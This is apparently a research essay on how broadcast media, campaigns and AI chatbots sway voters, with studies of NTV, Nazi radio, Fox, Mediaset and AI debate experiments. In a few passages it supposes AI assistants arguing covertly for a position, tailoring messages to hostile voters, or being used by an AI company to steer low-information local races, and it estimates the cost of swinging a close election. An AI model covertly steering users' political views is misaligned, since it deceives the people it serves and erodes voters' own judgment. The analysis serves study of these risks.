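In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas that could receive NTV with areas that could not. They argue that, after accounting for measurable differences between the areas, reception depended largely on accidents of the transmission network. Where people could receive NTV, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. The government party won about 23% nationally, and by simple arithmetic it would have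 won about 30% without NTV.

Areas that could receive NTV might have been less friendly to the government for other reasons. Survey data partly address this concern, since people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had stated the same voting intentions a month before the election. The size of the effect is less certain, because a 2009 version of the study by Enikolopov and colleagues put the government party's loss at 2.5 percentage points, less than a third of the published figure. Both estimates are larger than the effect of Fox in 2000, but only the higher one would be extraordinary.

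The Russian result shows how much one dissenting channel can matter to viewers who otherwise hear only one side. It also suggests how much the government gained from the other channels, since in areas without NTV no national channel challenged its message. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV.

German radio comes close to testing whether propaganda could move the same people in either direction. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news in its favor. After Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, the Nazis used the same transmitters to campaign for the March 5 election. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio before and after the takeover. The Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access while radio supported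 the republic, but access helped the Nazis during the 1933 campaign.

Radio's effect on the vote therefore depended on who controlled the transmitters, as someone worried about unequal power would predict. It is less clear that listeners were equally easy to move in both directions, because the message changed when the government did. During the campaign, the Nazis' opponents faced attacks by Nazi paramilitaries and arrest by the police. If the violence was worse in places with good reception, some of the apparent effect of radio was due to fear. Even with the radio and the violence, the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, short of a majority.

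### Audiences that turned against the message

Propaganda can drive some voters away from the side it promotes, and averages can hide this. Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections in 2014, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea and while Russian-backed separatists were fighting in the east. Russian television signals crossed the border, but the terrain let some Ukrainian settlements receive them clearly while neighboring ones got nothing. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared how these settlements voted and surveyed people in the area.

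Parties and candidates friendly to Russia did better in the parts of Ukraine where people could watch Russian television. The survey suggests that the broadcasts changed people's attitudes and did not merely bring existing supporters to the polls. But the effect was concentrated in places that had already supported pro-Russian candidates. Among Ukrainians already hostile to Russia, the broadcasts either had no effect or made them less likely to support such candidates.

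The net result depended on who lived within range. Suppose a broadcast raises the pro-Russian vote by 5 points among people sympathetic to Russia and lowers it by 3 points among everyone else. The pro-Russian vote then rises by 1.8 points in a region where 60% are sympathetic, but falls by 0.6 points where only 30% are. Russian television won votes for pro-Russian politicians on balance because voters in the borderland had long supported them. Elsewhere in Ukraine, the same programs might have lost those politicians votes.

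The terrain may have affected more than television reception, and towns near a hostile border in wartime can differ in ways that no survey captures. But a general difference between the settlements would not easily explain why sympathetic and hostile voters moved in opposite directions. Adena and colleagues found a similar split in Germany after the Nazis had consolidated power. Anti-Semitic broadcasts increased denunciations and attacks most in areas with a long history of anti-Semitism, and reduced them where anti-Semitism had been weak.

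This is only partly comforting to anyone who wants votes to reflect voters' own judgment. Hostile audiences resisted, but perhaps because they distrusted the speaker, in which case they would have rejected true reports too. The sympathetic audience moved further in the direction it already leaned. Peisakhin and Rozenas conclude that biased media polarizes the public by moving the two groups further apart.

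Voters also discount a source when they could have predicted its position. In a study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, Brian Knight and Chun-Fang Chiang found that newspaper endorsements influenced American voters when a paper backed a candidate it would not usually support. Endorsements that followed a paper's habits had no detectable effect. It is sensible to discount a biased source, but voters can do so only if they know which way it leans. Many people think of an AI assistant as neutral, so they have no particular reason to discount its advice.

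Knowing about a bias does not always protect viewers from it, though. DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that Fox News still changed how some viewers voted after they had four years to notice that it was conservative. They think this is most likely because viewers allow for bias, but not enough.

### How long the effects last

DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline in Fox's effect between 2000 and 2004, though it should have shrunk if viewers had been slowly learning to correct for the channel's bias. This doesn't mean that a viewer's change of mind lasted four years. Fox was on the air the whole time, its audience was growing and its slant was becoming stronger, so new persuasion could have replaced whatever wore off.

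Italy provides better evidence of a lasting effect. In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, later called Mediaset, reached some parts of the country years before others. It showed films, soap operas, sports and game shows, but no news. Berlusconi was then a businessman and did not run for office until 1994, when nearly all Italians could watch his channels. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared places that received the channels early with places that received them late. Berlusconi's party won about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994 in the places that received them early, and a difference remained for five elections.

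Commercial broadcasters go to wealthier places first, and those places might have favored a businessman's party anyway. To get around this, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei compared places where terrain made the signal stronger or weaker. They found the effect mainly among people who were very young or elderly when the channels arrived, the groups that watched the most television. Those who grew up with the channels did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less involved in civic life. The researchers conclude that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist style.

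Game shows contain no political claims for a fact-checker to correct or an opponent to answer. They did not deceive voters, and Berlusconi had no campaign to promote in the 1980s, so most definitions of manipulation would not apply. Dahl's idea of enlightened understanding fits the case better, because these viewers may have lost some of their ability to judge any politician. An AI system could conceivably have the same effect by doing children's homework for them, without ever mentioning an election.

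Lasting effects therefore seem to come from a habit kept up for years, or from a channel that stays on the air. A few weeks of radio in 1933 reversed an effect that had built up under the republic, which suggests that ordinary political persuasion is easier to replace. The chatbot experiments also suggest this, since most of the change from a single conversation disappears within months. An assistant that people consult every day for ten years would be more like Mediaset or Fox than like one of those conversations.

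### When broadcasts have moved many votes

DellaVigna and Gentzkow compared three studies of partisan news by their persuasion rates. The first is about Fox and the second is about NTV in Russia. They used the 2009 version of the NTV study. In the third, researchers gave newspaper subscriptions to randomly chosen households in Virginia a month before the 2005 election for governor.

| Source | Shift in vote share (points) | Persuasion rate |
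|---|---|---|
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | 0.4 | 11.6% |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | 2.2 | 10.2% |
| *The Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | 11.2 | 20.0% |

The shifts in votes differ by a factor of 28, but the persuasion rates differ by a factor of only two, so most of the difference between small and large effects came from how many people were watching or reading. The 20% rate is the least reliable of the three because it relies on people's own reports of how they voted. Subscriptions to the conservative *Washington Times* also seemed to raise the Democratic vote, though the increase could have been due to chance, so readers of either paper may simply have learned something good about the Democratic candidate.

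If persuasion rates are usually about this size, a broadcaster needs an enormous audience to change an election by much. It can get one when all the available news favors the same side, because viewers who want news have nowhere else to go. Competition probably also weakens each channel's effect on its own viewers. Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, although those towns may differ in other ways. Whether rival channels cancel out each other's effects is a separate question.

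Enikolopov and colleagues found that NTV had less influence on people who knew more about politics or used other sources of political news, and more on retired people, who watched much more television. Prior knowledge would be expected to reduce the effect if people treat a broadcast as evidence, since viewers who already know a lot have more to weigh against it.

Broadcast propaganda may sway more voters where parties are new or weak. Unity and Berlusconi's party were both only a few months old when they first stood for election, so voters had had little time to form loyalties to them. In Italy, corruption scandals had also just destroyed the parties that had governed for decades. American voters in 2000, by contrast, were choosing between two parties that had existed for generations.

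These conditions tend to occur together, and half a dozen elections are too few to separate their effects. Russia in 1999 had one-sided television, new parties and voters with little experience of competitive elections, so nobody can say which of the three mattered most. Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate for 2008 also doesn't fit the pattern well. If Fox gained the Republicans more than 6 points, a channel can move many votes even in a country with old parties and plenty of other news, provided enough people watch it for long enough.

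### From broadcasts to chatbots

The persuasion rate allows a rough comparison with AI. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, one open conversation with a chatbot moved 21% of participants on a yes-or-no question. If everyone assigned to that conversation had it, and no more than half already agreed with the chatbot's side, the persuasion rate was between 21% and 42%. That is up to four times the rate for Fox or NTV in the table. For the assistant that argued covertly, the same calculation gives 2% to 4%, and the true figure could be zero. Both rates are for survey answers, which are much easier to change than votes.

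A chatbot is probably more persuasive than a partisan news channel if it has a voter's full attention, and less persuasive if it only makes an occasional remark. With a persuasion rate of 40%, a campaign could shift an evenly divided electorate by one point by reaching 5% of voters. At the 10% rate typical of broadcasts, it would need to reach 20%.

Unlike chatbots, broadcasters cannot reply to their audience's objections, and they have to send everybody the same program. Russian television could not give its Ukrainian sympathizers one message and its opponents another, so it gained support among sympathizers but lost it among opponents. An AI system could take a milder line with hostile voters, or avoid politics with them altogether. In experiments, chatbots have moved people who initially disagreed with them, often more than they moved others. The backlash in Ukraine may therefore be a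 poor guide to how voters will respond to AI, at least while they do not see the chatbot as belonging to the other side.

The content of a broadcast is also public, so Martin and Yurukoglu could use transcripts of Fox's programs to measure how conservative it was each year. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and nobody outside an AI company can read what its assistant has told millions of people.

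Secrecy would also make it harder to find out afterwards what AI had done to an election. The studies of television could compare towns that had a channel with towns that didn't, because a hill blocked the signal or a cable company signed a contract late. An online assistant becomes available to a whole country on the same day, so there is no neighboring town without it to compare. The closest equivalent to a low channel number may be the assistant preinstalled on a phone. If two brands of phone had assistants with different political leanings, researchers could compare how their owners voted. But people choose their phones, and richer people choose different ones, so the two groups might have voted differently anyway.

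Television also reduced turnout, for reasons unrelated to bias. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe research by Gentzkow on the 1950s, when television reached some US counties years before similar ones. Where it had arrived, turnout in congressional elections fell by about 2 percentage points per decade, because people had given up local newspapers for television and knew less about local politics. Turnout fell much less in presidential elections, which television covered well. AI assistants might have the opposite effect, since some voters already use them to research judges and ballot measures they would otherwise have skipped. But assistants can only summarize local reporting if someone still produces it. If people stop paying for newspapers because an assistant summarizes them, there will be less reporting to summarize by the next election.

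## Party loyalty and the number of votes that can be moved

Fox News raised the Republican vote share by less than one percentage point in the American towns that had the channel by 2000. One likely reason is that most Americans were already loyal to a party. If party loyalty settles most votes before a campaign begins, even a superhuman persuader can compete only for the rest, which may be too few to change the winner of a lopsided race.

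### Why loyal voters are hard to move

*Party identification* is a lasting sense of belonging to a party, and it can survive disagreement with the party's policies. *The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell and colleagues, made it central to the study of voting. In *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002), Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler described it as a social identity, similar to belonging to a religion. A Catholic can disagree with the bishop and still go to Mass. Similarly, a woman who thinks of Democrats as people like her parents and coworkers might accept a chatbot's argument against the party's housing plan and still vote Democratic.

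Attention to politics matters too, and in John Zaller's model it has two opposite effects. People who follow politics closely receive nearly every message, but they recognize which side it comes from and already know the counterarguments, so they rarely accept one that goes against their party. People who ignore politics have little to resist with, but they seldom receive the message. An invented example shows how the two steps combine:

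| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it if they receive it | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| High | 90% | 3% | 2.7% |

The most attentive voters are the hardest to move here, and those in the middle are the easiest. AI assistants could change this, because people who never watch the news still use them for recipes and homework. If half of the least attentive group received the message, 20% of that group would change their minds, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Persuading them would probably take a sustained argument, though, since the assistant that slipped remarks about basic income into everyday conversations barely moved anyone.

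### What campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies. In most of the experiments, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, phone, advertising or a visit, and researchers compared them with voters it had not contacted. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election raised a candidate's support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaigns persuade about one in 800 of the voters they contact, and the most optimistic figure they think the evidence could support is one in 175.

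Their own studies tested door-to-door canvassing, which they expected to work better than mail or advertising. Canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and then explained where the candidates stood on it. For comparison, other voters got a visit with an unrelated message. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect of the canvassing was about zero. The same organization had shown it could persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, where it raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. Party loyalty could not help voters choose in that race because all the candidates were Democrats.

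Timing mattered as well. Canvassing in Ohio in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the gain had vanished by election day, and the same canvassing had no detectable effect when the organization repeated it in the fall. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters had heard the arguments from the news and settled on their party's candidate. This is a problem for a campaign with a persuasive chatbot, because the effects of a conversation fade within months, which favors using the chatbot late in the race, when voters may be hardest to move.

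Small average effects could hide a group of voters who are easy to persuade. In *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such a group by running 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, they showed 34,000 people either real campaign ads, drawn from a set of 49, or a car insurance ad for comparison. The average campaign ad moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Independents were no easier to move than Democrats or Republicans, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. These results suggest that most voters may be slightly movable, rather than neatly divided into loyal and persuadable groups.

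Online advertising has done no better. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) studied ads that a Democratic-leaning group showed more than 1.1 million times on Facebook and Instagram in randomly chosen areas of Florida in 2018. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote was −0.04 points, though the true effect could plausibly have been more than 1.5 points in either direction. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. This is a weak test of persuasion, because most of the presidential ads were aimed at a party's own supporters, and many were appeals for donations.

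All these experiments tested human canvassers and ordinary advertising. In the contest with experts, AI moved opinion nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did. If that ratio held in a general election, AI would persuade about one voter in 400 instead of one in 800. But the ratio might not hold. Most of the experiments also measured the effect of a single contact or ad, and effects too small to detect could add up over a campaign.

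### Loyalty or information

Two explanations for why campaigns persuade so few people have different implications for AI. Voters may reject anything that conflicts with their party, in which case better arguments won't help much. Or they may already know so much about the candidates that one more fact makes little difference, in which case a persuader who tells them something new could still persuade them.

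*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tested 291 messages about the 2020 presidential candidates in four survey experiments with 113,742 participants. Voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, who had been in the news every day for four years. Kalla gave the main results in an interview, *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (Grossmann, 2022). Messages about Biden, for or against him, moved the gap between the candidates by about 4 points, and messages about Trump moved it by about 1.5. Specific messages worked better than vague ones. Praise for Biden won over some Republicans, including people who identified strongly with their party.

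This is good evidence that voters resist persuasion partly because they hear nothing new. Kalla warned against expecting effects of the same size in a real campaign, since participants answered moments after reading the message. Still, the comparison between Biden and Trump suggests that party loyalty alone can't be relied on to stop a persuader. A chatbot that makes dozens of factual claims in a conversation has a good chance of including something the voter hasn't heard, particularly about a little-known candidate. It would be less likely to do so with a president whom voters have watched for years.

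### How many voters switch sides

Few voters change parties between elections, but the number is large compared with recent margins of victory. Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump’s Victory in 2024* uses repeated surveys of about 9,000 eligible Americans, with turnout checked against official records. About 5% of Biden's 2020 voters switched to Trump in 2024, and 3% of Trump's 2020 voters switched to Kamala Harris. Biden won 51.3% of the 2020 vote and Trump won 46.9%, so roughly 4% of 2020 voters changed sides.

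Trump won the 2024 popular vote by 1.5 percentage points. If the Biden voters who switched to him had instead voted for Harris, he would have lost it by more than 3 points. If about three in ten of them had voted for Harris, his lead would have disappeared, although a persuader would first have had to identify which Biden voters were about to switch.

The number of voters who switched is an imperfect measure of how many could be persuaded. Some may have switched because of prices or immigration, whatever the campaigns told them, and others who stayed loyal might have switched if they had heard the right argument. The 4% figure also covers four years, which is much longer than a campaign.

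Turnout changed more than party loyalty between 2020 and 2024. Biden's 2020 voters were three times as likely to stay home in 2024 as to switch to Trump. About a quarter of eligible adults voted for a different party, stopped voting or started voting, according to *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025).

Party loyalty gives little protection against persuasion aimed at turnout. A loyal Democrat who would never vote Republican might still decide that voting isn't worth the trouble. That decision moves the margin by one vote, half as much as switching parties would, but it may be much easier to bring about. In one general election, the canvassers Kalla and Broockman studied persuaded almost nobody to change sides but raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 percentage points.

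### The arithmetic of control

A simple formula shows how reach and loyalty together limit a persuader:

votes moved = reach × persuadable share × conversion rate

All three are fractions. The conversion rate is the share of persuadable voters reached who switch to the persuader's candidate, minus the share who switch away from that candidate.

Suppose 15% of voters are persuadable and a chatbot converts 12% of the persuadable voters it reaches. Even if it reached everyone, it would move only 0.15 × 0.12, or 1.8%, of the electorate. Closing a gap of one percentage point requires 0.5% of voters to switch, so the chatbot would have to reach 0.5/1.8, or 28%, of the electorate. Closing a five-point gap requires 2.5% to switch, which is more than the chatbot could move even if it reached everyone.

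If the conversion rate doubled to 24%, the required reach would fall to 14% for the one-point gap and 69% for the five-point gap. Reaching 69% is possible in theory, but few campaigns have ever held real conversations with two-thirds of a country.

The 15% and 12% are only illustrations. Experiments give better estimates of their product, because an average effect on everyone reached already includes the people who would never move. The table uses the experiments on campaign contact and on AI conversations about candidates in the United States and Canada. For the AI figures, it uses half the difference in voting intentions between people who talked with chatbots supporting opposing candidates.

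| Type of persuasion | Voters moved per 100 reached | Reach needed to close a 1-point gap | Reach needed to close a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact, US general elections, best guess | 0.125 | 400% | 2,000% |
| Campaign contact, US general elections, most optimistic | 0.57 | 88% | 438% |
| AI conversation, US presidential election, 2024 | 1.5 | 33% | 167% |
| Campaign contact, US ballot measures | 3.2 | 15% | 77% |
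| AI conversation, Canadian election, 2025 | 4 | 13% | 63% |

The AI figures are probably too high for a real election, because they come from paid participants who stated their intentions right after the conversation. Only about a third of the shift in Americans' candidate preferences remained a month later. If the effect on votes faded at the same rate, a chatbot that talked with every American voter a month before the election would close a gap of about one point.

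Getting people to talk with a chatbot is also hard. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought ads from Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering people a dollar to talk with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes, assuming conversations started through the ad had the same effect they had measured in a survey five weeks after a conversation.

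A one-point national gap is far larger than that, but some elections are much closer. In Florida in 2000, 269 switchers would have reversed Bush's 537-vote win. At 1.5 switchers per hundred conversations, a campaign would have needed about 18,000 conversations. With the response rate and costs that Chen and colleagues found, it would have to show the ad to about two million people and spend roughly $66,000. Even if two-thirds of the effect faded, the cost would be about $200,000, which is tiny for a presidential campaign. But no campaign knew beforehand that Florida would be so close. A campaign would have had to spend similar sums in every state that might decide the election, and it would still have lost in any year when the gap was wider.

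Better targeting would reduce the number of conversations needed. If the chatbot in the first example could identify the 15% who were persuadable, it would need to talk with only 28% of that group, or about 4% of the electorate. Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported in a summary for campaigns that early experiments had helped canvassers find more receptive voters, gaining an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. That estimate comes from a less reliable method than their randomized experiments. Targeting can't raise the example's 1.8% maximum, because it only spares the campaign from talking to people who aren't persuadable.

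On these figures, present AI could decide a close American general election, as could many other things. It would not give anyone a decisive persuasive advantage, because a candidate five points behind would still lose. A future system might provide one if it won over several times as many voters, kept them until polling day and reached most of the country.

### Where party loyalty protects less

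These limits come largely from contests between two familiar parties, but people also vote in primaries and on ballot measures. In Kalla and Broockman's review, campaign contact raised support for the campaign's side of a ballot measure by an average of 3.2 points. The estimate for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Voters in these contests can't simply choose their party's candidate, so they have more use for other information.

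Primaries can matter more than their small electorates suggest. In a district where one party always wins, that party's nominee will almost certainly take office. A persuader could try to influence the primary, where party loyalty doesn't help voters choose between candidates, and then rely on loyal voters to elect the nominee.

Local and judicial elections may be similarly exposed. The group that worked with Kalla and Broockman left flyers about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race while canvassing in North Carolina in 2016. Support for the group's candidate rose by about 9 points. People may have had the flyer beside them when they answered the survey, so the effect on actual votes was probably smaller. But voters were also most likely to ask Claude for help with these contests on Election Day, which gives an AI company an opportunity it lacks in a presidential race.

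Party loyalty is weaker where parties are new, as they were in Russia in 1999 and Italy in 1994. Where many parties compete, a voter can also leave one party without joining an opposing one. A Green voter may find it easy to switch to the Social Democrats but unthinkable to vote for the far right. Such a switch often leaves the same coalition in power, but it can matter a great deal when a party is near the threshold for entering parliament. If the threshold is 5%, a party with 4.9% of the vote needs only one more voter in a thousand to reach it.

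Loyalties also change over the years. Biden won Hispanic voters by 25 points in 2020, and Harris won them by 3 in 2024, according to Hartig and colleagues. They attribute such shifts mostly to changes in who turned out, so a group's margin can change a lot even if few of its members switch parties. Young people who have never voted may have no loyalty to overcome. A ten-year effort to influence which party they come to identify with could have effects that an experiment lasting a few weeks would miss.

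A persuader could even use party loyalty by convincing politicians. Danish voters changed their views on benefits when their party did, and many Americans adopted positions stated in letters from their legislators. An AI adviser that persuaded a party's leader could therefore shift the opinions of millions of people who had never talked with it, without changing how they voted.

Persuading followers directly may work too, at least on policy. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 48 messages on 24 issues. Americans were no less receptive to arguments when their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position. Loyalty seems to protect people's votes from persuasion much more than it protects their opinions on particular policies.

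### Whether fixed votes are better votes

Suppose that out of 100 voters, 47 always vote for A, 47 always vote for B, and six are undecided. If a persuader wins over four of the undecided voters, its candidate wins 51 to 49. The 94 committed voters kept their own views, but that would not reassure someone worried about unequal power, because the persuader's owner still decided the election.

Anyone who thinks votes must express the voters' own judgment must also ask what the 94 fixed votes express. Research by Lenz and by Achen and Bartels suggests that many loyal voters take their opinions from their party. If so, these voters resist persuasion out of party loyalty, not because they have judged the arguments and found them weak.

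But a loyal vote can also reflect judgment. Kalla pointed out to Grossmann that voters can learn a lot about a candidate from the party label, especially now that each party's politicians are so alike. A tenant who wants stronger rent controls may reasonably vote for the party that usually supports them without studying every candidate. Her vote expresses an earlier judgment, which remains a good one as long as the party hasn't changed and she would notice if it did.

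If a loyal voter would never notice that her party was governing badly, her loyalty protects bad politicians as well as shielding her from manipulation. She would ignore a journalist's evidence that her party's government was corrupt, just as she would ignore a persuader's lies about an honest one. Elections remove bad governments only if enough voters are willing to change sides, so even a realist like Popper would not want every voter to be this loyal.

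One of the few successful attempts at persuasion close to an election gave voters accurate information. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many of them didn't realize that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The group mailed them a correction, which shifted their vote by about 4 points in an experiment it ran with Todd Rogers and David Nickerson. Those voters changed their choice because they had learned something that mattered to them, and stronger party loyalty might have kept them from changing it.

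## Whether rival persuaders cancel out

The Oregon senator could have mailed those voters a reply. Voters who read both letters would probably have understood his record better than those who read only the first. John Stuart Mill made the same point about arguments in general in *On Liberty* (1859): "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He wanted people to hear opposing arguments in "their most plausible and persuasive form".

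Few voters get that chance, because the person who could make the best case against the housing plan is probably an economist they will never meet. If every party had an equally strong AI persuader, a voter could put her objections to an excellent advocate for each side in a single evening. One party's chatbot would tell her about the twelve cities where rents fell, and the other's would tell her about the eighteen where they didn't. If this is right, superhuman persuasion is dangerous only when one side has it, and voters would choose better than before once every side had it.

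### When rivals have a reason to reveal the truth

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out when competition between persuaders should inform people. They began in 2011 with a single persuader who never lies. Suppose a tax plan has a 30% chance of working, and a voter will support it only if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance. The party behind the plan commissions a study and has to publish the result. It chooses a method that gives a favorable result whenever the plan would work, and also in three out of seven cases where it would fail.

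Out of 100 such plans, the study gives a favorable result for all 30 that would work and for 30 of the 70 that would not. The voter knows how the study was designed, so she correctly concludes that a plan with a favorable result has a 50% chance of success, and she supports it. The party therefore wins her support for 60 of the 100 plans, although only 30 would work, without telling her anything false or relying on a mistake in her reasoning.

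If the opposing party can also commission a study, it will do so after a result that favors the plan, because it would otherwise lose her vote. A study that settles the question wins her back in half of those cases. If she were leaning against the plan, its sponsors would have the same reason to pay for such a study. As long as she is unsure, the party she leans against can only gain by revealing the truth, so the parties keep competing until she knows it.

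In 2017 Gentzkow and Kamenica showed more generally that rival persuaders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, provided that each can add any information to what the others reveal and nobody can take information away. Without that condition, competition may leave people better or worse informed.

Laboratory evidence supports the basic idea. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one persuader with two who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The lone persuader used a noisy signal, much like the party's study, and the listener followed it. Two competing persuaders revealed more in total, and the one who went first relied less on noise.

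Election campaigns only partly meet the theory's conditions. In the theory, persuaders must publish whatever they find, but the housing chatbot picked its twelve cities after seeing all thirty results. Voters in the theory also see everything both sides reveal, know how they produced it and weigh it correctly, whereas a real voter may hear from only one side, in private.

Two rivals may not be enough either. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyzes persuaders who each reveal information about the quality of their own proposal. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. A two-party election has the smallest number of rivals possible. Parties also investigate each other, which should help if voters believe what a party says about its opponent.

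### What happens when people hear both sides

Experiments on ordinary political messages give some support to Mill. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked Americans whether they would let a hate group hold a rally. 85% said yes when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, but only 45% did when it mentioned the risk of violence. Hearing both considerations seems to have helped people work out what they thought, because their answers fitted their own values more closely than the answers of people who heard only one. Those who cared more about order tended to oppose the rally, and those who cared more about freedom tended to allow it.

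Sniderman and Theriault gave both sides equal space and comparably good arguments. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman varied the quality of arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. Preserving open space, for example, was a strong argument for limiting growth, and the claim that the issue was too complicated for voters was a weak one against it. Opposing strong arguments roughly offset each other, but a strong argument won against a weak one, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it.

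Chong and Druckman judged an argument's strength by how effective other people found it, and they warned that a strong argument could rest on exaggeration or lies. Competition between persuaders therefore favors the most convincing argument, whether or not it is true.

Timing can also keep rival messages from cancelling out. In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave too much weight to the last message they heard because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. The effects of AI conversations also fade, so two equally persuasive chatbots would not cancel out if one reached voters a month before the election and the other the night before.

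#### Tests with AI on both sides

A small experiment suggests that balanced arguments from AI change fewer people's opinions than one-sided ones do. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed an issue with one of three chatbots. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed and 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so these percentages are rough.

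Whether people end up closer to the truth is a separate question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. By design, about half the readers started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

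Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, sometimes the false one, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, which could be due to chance. Part of the debate's larger gain may reflect its lower starting point, since those readers had more mistakes to correct. Final accuracy was still about nine points higher with debate. That is encouraging for competition, but debate readers still chose the false answer about 42% of the time, even though a leading model had defended the true one.

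In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached the right verdict on about 70% of controversial factual claims after a debate. According to earlier research reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate has helped most when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. Without such an advantage, it has not consistently beaten simply asking the judge for an answer. Chatbots usually know more than a voter about tariffs or rent control, so debates on those subjects might help her, but they don't know more than she does about what she cares about.

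A busy voter might ask her own AI assistant to read both sides and report back. Carro and colleagues tested this arrangement too, using models weaker than the debaters as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been chance. Neither model had much room to improve, but a voter still cannot assume that an assistant weaker than the campaigns' chatbots will protect her from them.

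The conspiracy theory experiments suggest one reason why listeners don't reliably pick out the truth. Costello and colleagues found that people thought the AI promoting a theory made better arguments than the AI debunking one, and told them more they hadn't heard before. But debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. The truth may therefore have had some advantage with a minority of listeners, even though the average effects were about equal.

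### How evenly matched rivals must be

Suppose two parties would have an even chance of winning if neither used AI, and that both now acquire persuaders. A simple formula gives the chance that party A wins:

P(A wins) = a^k / (a^k + b^k)

Here *a* and *b* are the two sides' persuasive strengths, which depend on how many voters their chatbots reach and how well the chatbots argue. The exponent *k* measures how much persuasion affects the outcome. At *k* = 0, persuasion makes no difference, and as *k* grows, the stronger persuader becomes more likely to win. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study groups competing for political favors.

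| A's advantage in strength | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| 5% | 51% | 62% | 92% |
| 19% | 54% | 85% | over 99% |
| 33% | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
| 55% | 61% | 99% | over 99% |

When persuasion matters little, a 5% edge barely improves a side's chance of winning. At *k* = 50, a side with that edge wins 92% of the time, and a party that kept it would have about a two-in-three chance of winning five elections in a row. The more persuasion matters, the more evenly matched the sides must be for the weaker one to keep at least a 40% chance. The stronger side's edge can be at most 50% at *k* = 1, 4% at *k* = 10 and 0.8% at *k* = 50.

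Nobody has measured *k* for a real election, but experience from campaigns suggests that it is low today. An example shows why stronger persuaders would raise it. Suppose voters who judge for themselves favor the better candidate by 55 to 45. If rival chatbots together determine a tenth of all votes, the other nine-tenths give the better candidate a lead of nine points. The worse candidate's chatbot would have to capture more than 19 of every 20 votes in that tenth to win. If the chatbots determine nine-tenths of all votes, the independent voters give the better candidate a lead of only one point, and the worse candidate can win with 51% of the votes the chatbots determine.

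#### Unequal access to the strongest models

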